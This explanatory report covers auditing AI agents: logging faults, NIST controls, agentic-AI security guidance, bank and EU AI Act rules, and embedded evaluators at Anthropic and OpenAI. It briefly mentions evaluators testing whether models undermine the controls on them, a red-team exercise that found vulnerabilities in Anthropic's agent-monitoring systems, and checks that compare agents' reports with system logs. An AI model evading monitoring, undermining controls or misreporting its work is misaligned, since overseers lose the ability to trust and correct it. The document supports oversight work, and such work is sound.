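| Programs writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
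| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The tests also left 12 broken lines in the log, and the program that read it skipped them without warning. The log was complete in Jing's main benchmark, where actions ran one after another, so a test with a single writer would not have revealed the fault.

The fix uses a lock so that only one program writes at a time. That program writes each entry in a single operation and waits for the system to save it to disk before continuing. Jing repeated the test five times at each number of writers and lost no entries, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay hardly matters for a training job that lasts hours. For live servers that record every order, the marketplace could give each program its own log and merge the logs later.

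Lost entries also make sampling less reliable. If the marketplace lost 9.66% of its 20,800 entries, about 2,000 actions could never appear in a sample. In the worst case, where all of those actions broke the rules, 59 clean samples would support only the conclusion that the violation rate is below about 14%. The losses would be concentrated in the busiest moments, when several agents were working at once.

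If each program numbers its entries, the auditor can look for gaps. It is better to test directly by having eight programs write 1,000 numbered dummy entries each and counting how many of the 8,000 arrive. A regular check should also count damaged lines.

Jing's system looks up approvals in the log before acting, so a long log can slow everything down. Finding the oldest record among 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds. After an improvement, it took 228 milliseconds, and finding the newest records took less than one. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two. Somebody may then decide to trim the log to speed it up. The marketplace should move old entries to a protected archive instead.

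### NIST's procedures and the six agencies' guidance

An auditor can take some of the questions from SP 800-53A, the companion document in which NIST publishes assessment procedures for its security catalogue. It describes three methods: examine documents and settings, interview the people responsible, and test the mechanisms.

For AC-5 (separation of duties), the assessor determines whether the organisation has identified and documented the duties it needs to separate and defined access to match. For AC-6 (least privilege), the assessor determines whether users, and processes acting for them, have only the access their tasks require. Two extensions of AC-6 are useful for agents: AC-6(7), which covers regular reviews of privileges, and AC-6(9), which covers logging the use of privileged functions.

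US federal agencies must apply NIST's controls to their own systems, and AC-5 and AC-6 are in the standard sets for systems of moderate or high impact. A private marketplace can use them voluntarily. The AC-5 procedure has the same weakness as the control, because the assessor starts from a list of duties that the organisation wrote. The marketplace's auditor should use the full conflict table as that list. NIST also lets organisations choose how thoroughly to apply each method, so anyone who receives an assessment should check whether the assessor tested the access or only read about it.

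More recent advice deals directly with agents. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" on May 1, 2026, with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, especially in critical infrastructure and defence. In its summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown counts over 100 recommendations and notes that they are not legally binding.

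Some of the recommendations are easy to turn into audit checks. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, sensitive actions should use temporary credentials, and a person should approve actions where a mistake would be costly. The agencies also recommend independent monitoring that compares agents' reports with system logs. At the marketplace, the auditor could compare the training agent's summary of a job with the platform's signed record. Other recommendations are harder to check because their wording is open to interpretation. For example, Chen may sincerely believe that no agent has "broad or unrestricted access", while an auditor reading the same permissions could disagree.

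### Bank guidance and the EU AI Act

US banks follow the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026 to replace their 2011 version. It is non-binding and aimed mainly at large banks. It expects validators to be independent and to have enough standing to get a model changed. An auditor can test that standing by looking for a model that changed during the year under audit because a validator objected. The guidance doesn't cover agents, so a bank can't treat a good validation report on its fraud model as evidence about the agents that retrain it.

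The EU's AI Act is binding, but its logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires providers to build these systems so that they automatically record events throughout their life. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an annual audit, because an operator that deleted logs after six months would have none from the first half of the year.

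The Act's two-person rule, in Article 14, applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule concerns a system's output, so it doesn't require a second person to approve a new model.

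These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Many older guides give the original dates, so operators should check the current text of the Act.

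The marketplace's model probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. If the marketplace reused the scores to decide who could buy on credit, the exception might no longer apply.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An internal auditor still works for the company under audit. This is a bigger problem at a leading AI company, where one chief executive may have authority over everyone who checks a model. In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside them.

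Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators with the necessary expertise and no equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices and has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

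METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, concluded from the lack of a veto that the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators, but the redactions can still limit what they publish.

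A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact for this assessment as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a set of predefined categories.

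METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the argument is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Auditors with inside access can find faults that outsiders would be unlikely to find. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix them, regardless of how much detail became public.

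### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a shorter review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms of Apollo's agreement.

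| Assessor | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of internal risk teams | Its findings, with no company veto | Anthropic can require it and decides what is sensitive |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
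| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with results on released models only | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce states that its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticised the narrow scopes and pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

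This restriction matters because documents and logs rarely show why people went around a rule. At the marketplace, an auditor might find the July role change in a log, but would have to talk to people to learn that Ana had asked Chen for it because a release was late. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

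The terms are still better than those of a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its sample contract required written approval before any release. Transluce now has editorial control of its report and can disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

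Even so, Transluce's published terms don't allow it to stop a release. OpenAI also approves which of its staff may take part, though Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

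### Terms for an outside auditor

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments. There are related standards to build on. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework that the auditing organisation AVERI published in January, with four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Expertise and methods matter as well as access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it. Most of the marketplace's separation is in that software.

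The marketplace could borrow several of these terms if a bank asked for an outside audit. It could let the auditor decide what to report, apart from a short list of redactions agreed in advance, such as the blocking threshold. The auditor could tell the bank whether a redaction affected the conclusions, and the board would get the full report. The marketplace may also want time to fix a flaw before the bank hears about it. OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a period, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed limit, say 30 days, would keep the marketplace from using repairs as an excuse for delay.

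The auditor should keep some tests secret from the marketplace, for the same reason that Ben hides his test orders from the training agent. Even very sensitive tests can be kept secret. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

An outside auditor also adds credentials that a thief could steal. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models in March and ran up a substantial bill, and that in May someone probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information either time. Chen should give the marketplace's auditor a separate, read-only identity with short-lived tokens, log everything it opens, and disable it on the day the audit ends.
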